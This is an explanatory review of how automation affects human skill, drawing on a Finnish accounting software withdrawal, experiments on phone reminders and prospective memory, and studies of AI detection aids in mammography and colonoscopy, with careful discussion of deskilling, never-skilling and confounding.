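Few employers switch off automation that works. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes what happened to the accountants at a Finnish company that did. The company had nearly 1,000 employees and kept the books for other firms. It used specialised software to handle fixed assets such as buildings, vehicles and machinery, whose cost a firm spreads over several years as depreciation. In Finland, the depreciation in a firm's accounts can differ from the depreciation it reports for tax, so someone has to track the difference every year to keep the books and tax returns reconciled.

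The software did this automatically and produced completed tax forms. In 2015 managers replaced both it and the main accounting system with a single general system that lacked these functions. The 2018 paper gives the software's period of use as over a decade. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), a fuller account of the same case based on 25 interviews, gives it as seven years, from 2008.

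The accountants now had to calculate depreciation in spreadsheets and fill in the tax forms themselves, and several times they did not know how. Nobody allocated the differences between book and tax depreciation, because nobody had realised that the old software had done this. The accountants therefore could not ask for the function when the new system was being planned, and others dismissed it as a "luxury feature". Some months after the change, clients and the tax agency began to ask why the balance sheets did not match, and one client asked how it could trust the company's figures.

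The accountants failed to start a task because they had never known, or no longer remembered, that it existed. This was not a silent failure, since the machine was gone. A test that gave them a depreciation problem to solve would have measured their ability to do the sum without revealing that they didn't know it had to be done.

Nobody had noticed the loss of skill while the software was running because the results were good. The tax office and auditors had no complaints about the reports, and when the tax office had a question, the software had usually prepared the answer, which one accountant recalled copying and pasting. The software could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at the explanations. The company had made one employee responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching the others, but some paid little attention in her sessions because the software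 would apply any new rule anyway. She left soon after the software was withdrawn.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues recognise that the case includes both deskilling and never-skilling. One accountant, who had been at the company for 15 years, had done the work by hand before the software arrived and had forgotten much of it. Another had never done it without the software.

The accountants recovered their skills partly by studying what the software had done. They opened old client records in it, compared its results with their own and copied its forms into spreadsheets. They also read the tax rules, worked through difficult cases together and wrote manuals. The company made outside training compulsory and paid the software's maker to trace the missing allocations. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

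All this evidence comes from people's recollections in interviews. Nobody tested the accountants before, during or after their years with the software, and only a handful of those interviewed had done this work both with and without it. Some of the disruption would have happened even if the accountants had kept all their skills, because the work takes longer by hand. But slower work does not explain why nobody made the allocations, or why one accountant, when a director asked where some figures in a tax report came from, could say only that they came from the software.

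The managers still wanted automation and tried to have the new system take over the more repetitive steps. They also told team leaders to stop ruling on what was right or wrong and to help only when nobody in the team could work out the answer.

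## Phone reminders, habits and remembering to act, 2011 to 2026

Unlike the Finnish accountants, who did not know that a task existed, people usually know that they have a pill to take or an email to send. They still have to remember it at the right moment, which requires prospective memory.

Many people now rely on their phones to remind them to do things. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading, and much of their early work on it concerned memory for facts. In 2011 Sparrow, Liu and Wegner found that people remembered trivia less well when they had saved it on a computer than when they had deleted it. Reminders address a different problem, because people can remember what they meant to do and still not think of it in time.

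### Remembering in the middle of other work

Most laboratory studies of prospective memory follow a design that Einstein and McDaniel published in 1990. A person works through an ongoing task, such as deciding whether strings of letters are words. The experimenter also asks her to press a special key whenever a target appears, such as the word "dance". The target typically appears only three to six times, and her score is the share of targets she responds to. The action is so simple that she is unlikely to have forgotten it, so a miss usually means that she did not notice the target or did not connect it with her intention. Unlike Mackworth's observers, who only watched for rare events, people in these experiments have other work to do, as does the clerk in the benefits office.

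A person can remember to respond to a target in two ways. One is to keep watching for it, which takes attention. Smith showed in 2003 that people with a target to remember responded more slowly to the other words in the task, and that those who were slowest caught the most targets. The other is to concentrate on the task and have the intention come to mind when the target appears.

Ball, Peper and Robison (2024), in *Reminders Eliminate Age-Related Declines in Prospective Memory*, explain that an intention comes to mind most easily when the target is specific and the ongoing task already draws attention to it. Someone reading words one by one will probably react to "peach" if that was the target. If the target is any fruit, she has to keep the intention in mind and check whether each word names one. Similarly, a clerk may remember to pass on a particular person's claim as soon as she reads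 the name, but has to stay alert if her manager wants to see any unusual claim.

### Five reminders and then none

With a reminder, a person can stop watching for the moment to act. Craig Fellers and Benjamin Storm tested what happens after people have relied on reminders in their 2026 paper *Offloading Reduces Prospective Memory Learning*. Fellers's 2024 dissertation at the University of California, Santa Cruz, *Effects of Offloading on Concurrent Prospective Memory Tasks*, gives the procedure and figures in detail.

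Students working online decided whether words belonged to a category, such as whether baseball is a sport. They also had to remember to press the spacebar at any word with a double letter and at any word with three syllables. In one condition they had no reminders. In the other, one of the two kinds of target word appeared in bold with the important letters underlined, as a reminder. Every student went through both conditions, with a different task and different targets in each.

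The first phase had 160 trials, including five targets for each intention. At the end of the reminder condition, one more target appeared in ordinary type, without its expected reminder. The second phase had 320 trials, again with five targets for each intention. Fellers told the students that there would be no more reminders and repeated both rules.

The table compares results from three of the dissertation's experiments. The last two columns both come from the second phase, when nobody had reminders.

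| Experiment | Targets caught with a reminder | Caught when the reminder failed to appear | Caught later, after having had a reminder | Caught later, never having had one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two intentions, one with bold type | 93% | 10% | 24% | 39% |
| Four intentions, two with bold type | 96% | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Two intentions, one with bold type and "Press Spacebar Now" | 96% | 15% | 27% | 37% |

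In the first of these experiments, which had 108 students after exclusions, a gap as large as that between 24% and 39% would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. The 10% in the second column shows how completely the students relied on the reminder instead of watching for the target themselves. That figure comes from a single target at the end of a phase in which their attention was fading, but they had caught 29% of the last targets for the intention that never had a reminder.

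*Relying on reminders could be weakening your memory skills* (Setionago, 2026), a news report on the published paper, describes two experiments that recruited 130 and 280 students. Those numbers match the dissertation's experiments with two intentions. Setionago does not mention the experiment with four intentions, in which the later gap was only three points and could easily be due to chance. Fellers suggests that the instructions in that experiment were so complicated that students kept watching for all four kinds of target, including those with reminders. They did catch more of the targets whose reminder failed to appear. The uncertainty ranges of the two results also overlap, so the effect may be real in both experiments but smaller than 15 points.

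The last experiment split 280 students between two kinds of reminder. The group that saw only bold type had almost the same result as before, 24% against 39%, with nearly the same number of students. The other group also saw "Press Spacebar Now" in large red letters. Its figures differ from the earlier ones, which makes it the more informative replication.

### Did they get worse, or fail to get better?

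According to Setionago, former reminder users scored below "the baseline level", which is the score in the same phase of students who had relied on their own memory throughout. Nobody measured how well students could carry out an intention unaided before it had a reminder, so the experiments can't show that they declined. The students had also been doing the tasks for only minutes, so they had hardly any skill to lose. If reminders did harm here, it was closer to preventing students from learning a skill (never-skilling) than to making them lose one (deskilling).

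Fellers and Storm argue that students who had to find the targets themselves got useful practice, which the reminder took away. They conclude that reminders "can undermine the very practice required to develop durable, internal memory skills". But nobody visibly improved with practice. In the first experiment in the table, students without reminders caught about 51% of targets in the first phase and between 35% and 39% in the second.

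Targets were half as frequent in the second phase. Fellers thinks this may have hidden any improvement, since people tend to miss rarer things more often. The students were probably also getting tired or bored, so practice may have kept scores from falling further. An experiment with equally frequent targets in both phases, and an unaided test before the first, would show whether practice raises scores.

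The results for the red-letter reminder are another problem for this explanation. In the second phase, students who had seen it did 10 points worse on the intention it had supported and 9 points worse on the intention that never had a reminder. They had practised the second intention unaided throughout, though they had also caught fewer of its targets in the first phase (41%, against 59% for students with no reminders). Missing practice with one kind of target does not readily explain a loss on both. Fellers suggests that students may have found the reminded task so easy that they felt they were doing well and put less effort into the rest. Students whose reminder was only in bold type later did worse only on the intention it had supported.

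An experiment by Guo and colleagues (2023), which Fellers describes, comes closer to separating the habit of checking a clock from the skill of knowing when to check. People had to press a key once a minute while doing another task, and could call up a clock whenever they liked. For some, a timer also appeared automatically five seconds before each press was due. When the timer stopped appearing, these people pressed the key on time less often than people who had never had it, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they checked the clock. Presumably, the people who had been given the timer had not learned when to check.

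People may also learn less from the start if they expect help. In *Great Expectations*, a preprint on three experiments, people did three rounds of a task with their targets listed on the screen and a fourth without the list. Those who knew before the fourth round that the list would be gone put more effort into learning the targets and remembered to act on more of them. This suggests that telling people about a planned interruption to reminders before they learn their tasks, rather than when the reminders stop, is an easy precaution.

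The effect of reminders also depends on how much people trust them. *Let it Go*, another preprint, reports an experiment in which 320 students had reminders that worked always, half the time or never. When the reminders unexpectedly disappeared, students whose reminders had always worked did worse than those whose reminders had never worked. Reminders made students think less often about what they intended to do, but only after they had found the reminders reliable, much as the attentional model of complacency predicts.

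By contrast, *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, a review of research on reminders, reports that Scarampi and Gilbert found no effect of earlier reminder use on later unaided memory, at least in the short term. Participants dragged numbered circles to the bottom of a screen in order, except for certain circles that belonged at another edge. They could remind themselves by moving each of those circles towards its assigned edge at the start. The instructions changed each round, so participants had no lasting target to get better at noticing, which may be why reminders did no harm.

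In a second experiment, Scarampi and Gilbert made some people use reminders and others rely on memory, and then let everyone choose. People tended to stay with whatever they had been doing, including those made to rely on memory, who might have done better with reminders. Someone can therefore keep relying on prompts without having become worse at remembering.

### What people gain from a reminder

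The review warns against treating reminders mainly as a danger. In one experiment it cites, people forgot to carry out about 45% of their intentions when they relied on memory and about 5% when they used reminders. A person who gives up reminders to preserve her memory can expect to miss more appointments.

Offloading can also free memory for other material. In experiments by Storm and Stone (2015), people studied a list of ten words in one computer file and then another ten in a second file. They remembered the second list better if they had saved the first. The benefit appeared only when saving was reliable and the first list was long enough to interfere with remembering the second. Saving eight words helped, but saving two did not. Later researchers found that saving a list helped people solve mathematics problems.

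Fellers expected a similar benefit for intentions but didn't find one. Students with a reminder for one intention were no better at remembering the other, and with the red letters they were clearly worse. Saving a file removes words that would otherwise interfere with new ones, whereas the attention a reminder frees may go unused. But the results are mixed. Fellers cites an experiment by Dupont and colleagues (2023) in which people who offloaded their most valuable intentions remembered more of the less valuable ones. Age may also matter. In *Age group and experience impact partial cognitive offloading* (2026), young adults remembered unsaved words better after saving others, but older adults did not.

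Ball and colleagues had younger adults and people over 55 judge the number of syllables in words while watching for targets. When the targets were specific words, the two groups did equally well without reminders. When the targets were four categories, such as fruit, older adults caught fewer of them, but a reminder removed the difference. Earlier studies had found that reminders helped both age groups about equally, so the gap remained. Whether reminders close the gap may therefore depend on how much watching the task requires.

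The reminder in this experiment was a list of the targets at the top of the screen. It gave no signal when a target appeared, so participants still had to look up and compare the list with the current word. Ball and colleagues tracked participants' eye movements and think older adults closed the gap by checking the list more often. A list like this supports self-initiated action, whereas the bold type in Fellers's experiments replaced it. That difference may affect how dependent people become on reminders, but none of these studies compared the two kinds of reminder and then took both away.

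### From minutes to days

The first phase of Fellers's experiment probably lasted about ten minutes, since twice as many trials took about 20 minutes in an earlier experiment. The students had seen a handful of reminders, lost nothing by missing a target, and began the second phase immediately. Surprisingly, even this little exposure made a difference, but an effect that appears so fast may not last. Five targets are too few to show whether former reminder users would have caught up after another ten minutes. McDonald's small crossover trial found no clear sign of harm after two months of reminders.

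Remembering to press a spacebar at the word "gallon" also differs from remembering to collect a child from school, because collecting the child matters to the person and other events in the day bring it to mind. The experiments are better evidence that reminders can replace practice than they are of how much years of smartphone use harm memory. They also provide little evidence about people who give up on a hard problem after losing access to a chatbot, because none of the tasks required persistence.

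Silva, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *Between Alarms and Scheduling*, asked 152 students in Portugal to send an email at 7 pm two days later. They randomly assigned the students to set a reminder, schedule the email in advance or rely on memory.

| | Reminder | Scheduled email | Memory only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email sent within 15 minutes of 7 pm | 84% | 92% | 37% |
| Average confidence beforehand, out of 100 | 89 | 93 | 65 |
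| Times they recalled thinking about the study | 3.5 | 2.6 | 5.8 |

Students who relied on memory to send the email thought about the task most often but did far worse than those who set a reminder or scheduled the email. All three groups remembered about as much of a news video they watched after receiving the instructions, so reminders and scheduling did not help students remember other material. Silva and colleagues did not ask the students to send another email unaided, so the study cannot show whether reminders left them less able to remember.

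Four of the 51 scheduled emails silently failed to go out on time, possibly because of a setup mistake or a system error, and none of those four students sent the email by hand within the 15 minutes. Checking would have taken a moment, but students who had already scheduled an email had little reason to think of it at 7 pm.

### Acting on the alert instead of the situation

Stawarz, Cox and Blandford (2015), in *Beyond self-tracking and reminders*, ran a four-week study of how different cues affect habit formation. Reminders helped people repeat the behaviour but hindered it from becoming a habit. Event-based cues, which are things that already happen during the day, made the behaviour more automatic. Positive reinforcement had no effect. Stawarz and colleagues also reviewed 115 apps meant to build habits and found that they focused on reminders and self-tracking and did not support event-based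 cues.

*Investigating the impact of adding plan reminders on implementation intentions* (Wicaksono, Hendley and Beale, 2019) is a study of people reporting what they had eaten for lunch. The groups with reminders scored lowest on a questionnaire measuring how automatic this behaviour was. But people who have just seen an alert know what made them act, and may rate the behaviour as less automatic for that reason alone. A count of lunch reports after the alerts stopped would be better evidence. The researchers write that people tend to forget the behaviour once reminders are gone, but they give no figures for this.

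The likely mechanism is that the reminder itself becomes the cue for the action. *How does habit form* (2022), a guide to research methods, describes a habit as a learned association between a context and a response. If a woman takes a pill every day when she finishes breakfast, finishing breakfast eventually prompts her to take it. If she instead takes it when her phone buzzes at eight each morning, she repeats the action just as often, but it always follows the buzz. Breakfast may be earlier or later, and she doesn't need to notice it. After a month she has a dependable routine, but the phone starts it, so on a morning when the battery is dead, finishing breakfast doesn't prompt her to take the pill.

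Fellers's students may have learned something like the prompt dependency that behaviour therapists describe in only ten minutes. Once bold type reliably marked the targets, they could respond to the type and ignore the letters, so they missed a double letter in plain type.

One remedy is to choose in advance the situation that will prompt the action. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed "implementation intentions", plans of the form "If situation X happens, then I will do Y". Such a plan makes the situation easier to notice and links it to the action beforehand. Wicaksono and colleagues cite an analysis in which these plans had a medium-to-large effect on whether people reached their goals, although they work less well for people who don't much want to act.

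People can also forget the plan, so Wicaksono and colleagues tested reminders of it in a four-week study that asked people to report their mood each day. The reminders repeated the plan ("Remember, if X happens, then do Y") rather than telling people to report their mood now. They arrived five or six hours early, so people could not just act on the alert and still had to notice the situation themselves. Those who received them reported their mood more regularly and remembered their plan better than those who had a plan without reminders. The study had too few participants to measure automaticity, so we don't know whether they would have kept going for longer without the messages.

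Reminders may be most useful when someone is starting a new behaviour. Judah (2015), a thesis on how habits form, found that people with better prospective memory made larger early gains in a new behaviour and went on to form stronger habits. If other people form weaker habits because they forget in the first weeks, an alert could remind them during that period, and an event-based cue could then replace it. None of these studies tested that switch.

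Forming a habit is not always worth the effort, however. Gardner (2024), in *What is habit*, suggests that habits may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a lasting change in behaviour. Fellers cites a review of 12 randomised trials in which text messages improved blood pressure in patients with hypertension and how regularly they said they took their medication. For a patient who can keep receiving the messages, that benefit probably matters more than whether she would remember without them.

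She might get both by taking the pill after breakfast and setting a backup alert for an hour later. But if the alert always comes, she may start waiting for it, as pilots reportedly did with the altitude alert. If it sounded only when she had not yet recorded taking the pill, she could at least see how often she had needed it.

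## AI that marks medical images, 2004 to 2026

Software that marks suspicious spots on a medical image gives a doctor much the same kind of cue as the bold type in Fellers's experiments. Unlike in those experiments, the doctor has usually had years of practice without the cue, and a missed target can be a cancer.

### Markers on mammograms

Radiologists had software that marked mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast screening, long before the present AI boom. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi and colleagues (2004) studied what happens when such software is wrong. Twenty readers judged 60 sets of mammograms, 30 of which showed cancer, with the software's output. The researchers chose the images so that the output was wrong for half of the cancers, far more than a reader would meet in practice. Nineteen other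 readers then judged the same images without the software.

Readers who had the software found a smaller share of the cancers than readers without it, and the gap was widest for cancers the software had failed to mark correctly. Both groups saw the same images, so these were omission errors made when the software failed silently, much like those of Skitka's students. The comparison is weaker than Skitka's in one respect, because the researchers recruited the second group afterwards instead of assigning readers to groups at random.

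Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation bias in mammography*, studied commission errors. They told 27 radiologists that an AI system had rated each mammogram on the standard scale of suspicion, but the researchers had supplied the ratings themselves. The first ten ratings were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggested rating was correct, the least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly and the most experienced about 82%. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% for the least experienced and 46% for the most experienced.

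These experiments included unusually many failures so that researchers could study them. The newer software does well in screening studies, where failures occur at ordinary rates. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI, Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, while radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do. Eisemann and colleagues (2025) found 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without among some 460,000 women in Germany, but this comparison is less reliable because radiologists chose when to use the AI.

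Radiologists may find more cancers in total with AI but miss some they would have caught by themselves. Doctors learn of some of these later, when a woman develops symptoms between screenings. A 2026 follow-up of the Swedish trial found 1.55 cancers diagnosed between screenings per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that AI caused radiologists to miss more cancers than it helped them find. The trial did not examine how well those radiologists would read mammograms if they lost the software.

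### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

The best-known evidence on that question comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can mark possible adenomas on the live video. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. But nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma that the doctor missed, so a fall in the rate could mean that doctors are missing more adenomas or that fewer patients have them.

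Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied past records from four Polish centres that had joined a trial of detection software. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. It arrived between 25 November and 14 December 2021, and from then on it was switched on or off for each day's patients according to the date. The comparison left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software arrived, while doctors got used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

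| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. That is a drop of 6.0 percentage points, or about 21% of the earlier rate. The 95% confidence interval for the absolute drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true change might be slight or more than a third of the original rate.

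The researchers also adjusted for patients' age and sex and for differences between doctors, which gave an odds ratio of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). Without adjustment, the odds were 226 to 569 before and 145 to 503 after, a ratio of 0.73. Odds compare patients with an adenoma found to patients without one, so an odds ratio of 0.69 does not mean that doctors found adenomas in 31% fewer patients.

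### Fewer adenomas found, or fewer to find

The result drew wide attention, and some accounts treated it as proof that AI had eroded doctors' skill within three months. The last row of the table is a reason for caution, because on days when the software was on, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they found before they had any software.

Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 points. If neither the doctors nor the patients had changed, the rate on AI days should have been around 36%. The doctors' own searching may have deteriorated so much that the software made up only half of the loss. Alternatively, patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower the rate on both kinds of day, and this software may have added little.

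Comparing AI days with other days in the same months is fairer than comparing before with after, because patients got AI or not depending on the date, so the two groups should have been similar. The difference between them is only 2.9 points, and one that large would arise by chance about one time in five. This comparison estimates what the software adds while it is on, but it cannot show whether doctors had become worse since the autumn, because every patient in it was seen after the AI arrived.

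There is good reason to think that the patients differed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more people from their waiting lists for diagnostic examinations. Patients in the second period were more often men, which, as the researchers point out, should have raised the detection rate. They were also slightly younger (median age 59, down from 62), which should have lowered it. The researchers adjusted for age only by separating patients under 60 from the rest, though a 75-year-old is more likely to have an adenoma than a 61-year-old. They also could not adjust properly for the reason for referral, because it was missing from the records of more than a third of the colonoscopies.

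The doctors also seem to have been busier after the AI arrived. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and a doctor with a full list may spend less time examining each bowel. Nobody recorded how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their looking. However, the four centres contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 of the earlier colonoscopies, all so close to 200 that the total of 795 may reflect how someone compiled the records more than how busy the clinics were.

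The number of adenomas per patient weakly suggests that the mix of patients changed. Among patients with at least one adenoma, doctors found an average of 1.91 each before and 1.92 after. A less careful search should also find fewer second and third adenomas, whereas an influx of patients with no adenomas would leave the average unchanged. But the uncertainty on that comparison is about a third of an adenoma either way, so doctors could still have searched slightly less carefully. They found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at almost exactly the same rate in both periods.

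The fall was also uneven. Rates dropped by 12.1 and 8.4 percentage points at the two centres that started highest, and by about 1 and 4 points at the other two. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the rate for the 14 men from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. More than half of the overall fall therefore came from five people whose rates had started unusually high. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean could explain the pattern across centres, because a rate that is high partly by luck tends to be lower next time. It cannot easily explain a fall in the combined rate for all four centres, unless that rate was also high by chance in the autumn.

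### Lost skill or less effort

Even if the doctors really did find a smaller share of the adenomas present, it would still be surprising if they had lost the ability to recognise one. They had decades of practice, and they did almost half of their colonoscopies in the second period without AI, so they never stopped using the skill. The analysis includes about 39 colonoscopies with AI per doctor, and the first weeks and any screening work would add some more. Casner's airline pilots, by contrast, had not practised radio navigation for years.

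Reduced effort is a more likely explanation. The doctors knew whether the software was running because they could see its marks on the screen. A doctor who has help one day and none the next may find the unaided work more tiresome, or may have got used to letting her eyes rest until a mark appears. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards this explanation, suggesting that clinicians who over-rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when deciding without it. Those words describe attention and motivation, although the title of their paper refers to deskilling.

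The remedy for a missed adenoma depends on why the doctor missed it. A doctor who no longer recognises subtle growths needs training, while one who recognises them but looks too briefly needs a reason to look longer. If the centres had kept video of the examinations, independent experts could have counted the adenomas that were visible on screen but missed, and measured how much of the bowel wall the doctor never brought into view. They could also have determined whether the second group of patients had fewer adenomas.

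In a letter to the journal that published the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues (2022) in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when AI was on, and they more often mistook normal tissue for polyps. Levartovsky and Kopylov conclude that doctors using these systems "wait for algorithmic cues" and look for the software's marks rather than for polyps. This is the closest evidence in medical imaging research of people waiting for a prompt, but it covers doctors only while the software is running, so it is evidence of complacency rather than loss of skill. The shorter eye movements may also be partly a sensible way to save effort, if the marks are usually right.

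### Letters, a reply and a trial in Norway

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in another letter under the study's own title, object to reading the result as a reason to retreat from AI. They distinguish automation bias from what they call "skill reallocation", in which a doctor practises a task less because a tool does it reliably and attends to something else. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden folds of the bowel. That is possible, but the Polish data contain no sign of it. Doctors who had redirected their effort so usefully should have found as many adenomas on AI days as they used to, or more.

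Levartovsky and Kopylov say that AI has helped little with sessile serrated lesions, growths that look quite different from ordinary adenomas and that the Polish study did not count. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that any deskilling might be worse for these lesions, because finding them takes more thought. They describe their own study as meant to generate hypotheses, and say that clinical studies must now determine whether the effect is real.

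The reply also repeats the original paper's argument that randomised trials of detection software can overstate the benefit of AI. In most of these trials, the same doctors work with AI for some patients and without it for others. If working with AI makes them less careful when they work without it, the comparison group's detection rate drops and the AI looks better than it is. Someone who saw only the second period of the Polish figures would conclude that AI had raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, and would not know that it had been 28.4% before.

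In a survey of US health-care workers reported by Scientific American, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one, and treated it as an early signal. At least two other studies have since looked for the same decline in colonoscopy and not found it.

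The more useful of them is a Norwegian trial. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study. The trial used a slightly different measure, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. This measure needs no laboratory confirmation, but it depends on the doctor's estimate of size.

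| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, found more polyps while the AI was on, but the experienced doctors did not. Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced.

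The AI raised the less experienced doctors' score without teaching them much, as McDonald's reminders did with residents. Their final figure of 36.3%, which would mean they kept half of what they gained, is inflated because three of the seven did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and two of those three had low rates. Giving each doctor the same weight as in the first phase lowers the figure to about 30%, and the trial's own model, which allows for differences between doctors, also shows practically no change.

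These doctors might have been expected to improve anyway, since an average of about 17 months passed between their first and last phases. The trial had no group that had never used AI, so it cannot rule out never-skilling. But Pedersen and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after about 300 colonoscopies, so a flat detection rate may be normal at this stage.

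For the experienced doctors, the right group to compare with the Polish study, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end would mean a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The two studies disagree less than the words "deskilling" and "no deskilling" suggest, since chance alone would produce a difference as large as theirs about 7% of the time.

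The Polish and Norwegian studies also tested different things. The Polish doctors were alternating between days with AI and days without, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade over time once the AI is gone. A lapse of effort would fade like that, but a lost skill should have been most obvious in the last phase, after the AI was removed, especially as the experienced Norwegians had each done about 180 colonoscopies with AI. A brief dip could still have gone unnoticed in an average taken over several months. The trial's records could show whether one occurred, if someone compared each doctor's first 20 colonoscopies after the removal with the later ones.

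The other contrary result comes from a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, which followed endoscopists at a single centre for three years and matched more than 4,700 colonoscopies on patients' characteristics. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on the study, detection without AI did not deteriorate after the software arrived. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients at the outset went on improving without AI, and those below that level neither improved nor declined. The editorial calls this "the first robust evidence" against deskilling, which is generous for one centre whose research team included developers of the software. Over three years, doctors may also improve for reasons unconnected with AI, and such gains could cover a loss. (The editorial is mistaken in describing the Polish decline as greatest among less experienced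 endoscopists, since all 19 were experienced.)

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same study, uses the supplementary tables to show that doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without AI than with it. The rate for invasive cancer was more than double without AI. The letter suggests that the marks draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. If so, the harm would occur while the AI is on, and a rising adenoma detection rate would hide it.

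Marks on a screen are unlikely to have made experienced doctors overlook half of all invasive cancers, which are usually much easier to see than a small polyp. It is more likely that patients with cancer were more likely to have their colonoscopy without AI, for some reason that the matching did not capture. That would mean the software was not at fault, but it would also weaken the study, because the same imbalance could affect its reassuring result about detection without AI.

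### Remedies proposed and tested

The simplest proposal is for doctors to look first and then consult the AI. The Association of American Medical Colleges article *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?* quotes the psychiatrist Arthur Lazarus recommending this to everyone, and the medical educator Youngjin Cho has written similar guidance for students. The article cites no trial of either recommendation.

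Radiologists can easily follow this advice to look first, since a mammogram stays on the screen, but an endoscopist watching live video would have to pass the camera through the bowel twice. The German screening software partly followed this order. If a radiologist judged an image unsuspicious and the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted a second look. This helped to find cancers, but Eisemann and colleagues did not test whether it preserved skill. Expecting help may also make the first look worse. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment based on mammography, by Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020), in which people searched less well when they expected computer marks afterwards.

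Both letters on the Polish study recommend scheduled sessions with the AI off. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to hold them during routine work or in simulation, and to track performance with and without AI separately. Levartovsky and Kopylov want them for trainees, along with structured tests of competence.

The Polish centres had the AI off for nearly half of their colonoscopies, though they didn't intend this as a remedy. That is more unaided practice than any hospital is likely to schedule, yet the detection rate in those unaided colonoscopies fell. If the fall was real, switching the software off from time to time does not prevent it. Ten minutes of manual work helped people in the 1996 flight simulation, but this does not contradict the Polish result, because nobody tested them without the automation afterwards. Unaided sessions might need something more, such as telling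 doctors afterwards what they missed, since feedback of that kind helped Mackworth's observers.

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, suggests to AAMC that AI tools could periodically test or coach their users, and points to the simulator checks that airline pilots must pass. Software could do this by withholding its marks from a few images with known findings. This would measure omission errors directly and give doctors who expected such tests a reason to keep looking. On live patients, it would be acceptable only if someone rechecked the images immediately. However, regular simulator sessions had not kept all of Haslbeck's long-haul captains up to standard.

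Researchers have done more to test psychological techniques that make people stop and think before accepting a machine's output. In their reply, the Polish researchers cite an experiment by Kunar and Watson (2023) in which people were better at detecting cancers when the instructions described the aid's fallibility in a certain way. This result is a little more hopeful than Skitka's findings on warnings, but the experiment measured how well people performed with the aid, not how well they performed without it afterward.

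Hospitals could also give AI only to the doctors who benefit. Pedersen and colleagues favour giving it to trainees and doctors early in their careers, because experienced doctors in the Norwegian study gained nothing. But AAMC describes a Danish study in which experienced endoscopists' detection rate rose by more than 12%, while inexperienced endoscopists did not improve significantly. Until someone explains the difference, hospitals cannot safely use either study to decide who should have the software.

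Trainees who learn with AI might never acquire the skill themselves, a concern called never-skilling, but the little evidence available is encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent colonoscopies of doctors trained with AI and doctors trained conventionally. Those trained with AI had better quality measures. But the study was retrospective and had only six endoscopists, so one gifted trainee in the AI group could have produced the result.

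## Chat assistants: errors accepted and skills after removal, 2023 to 2026

Detection software for colonoscopy only marks spots, which an endoscopist can then judge by eye. Chatbots such as ChatGPT answer almost any question in finished prose. They run on large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text. Users can still make commission errors, as well as omission errors when an answer leaves something out.

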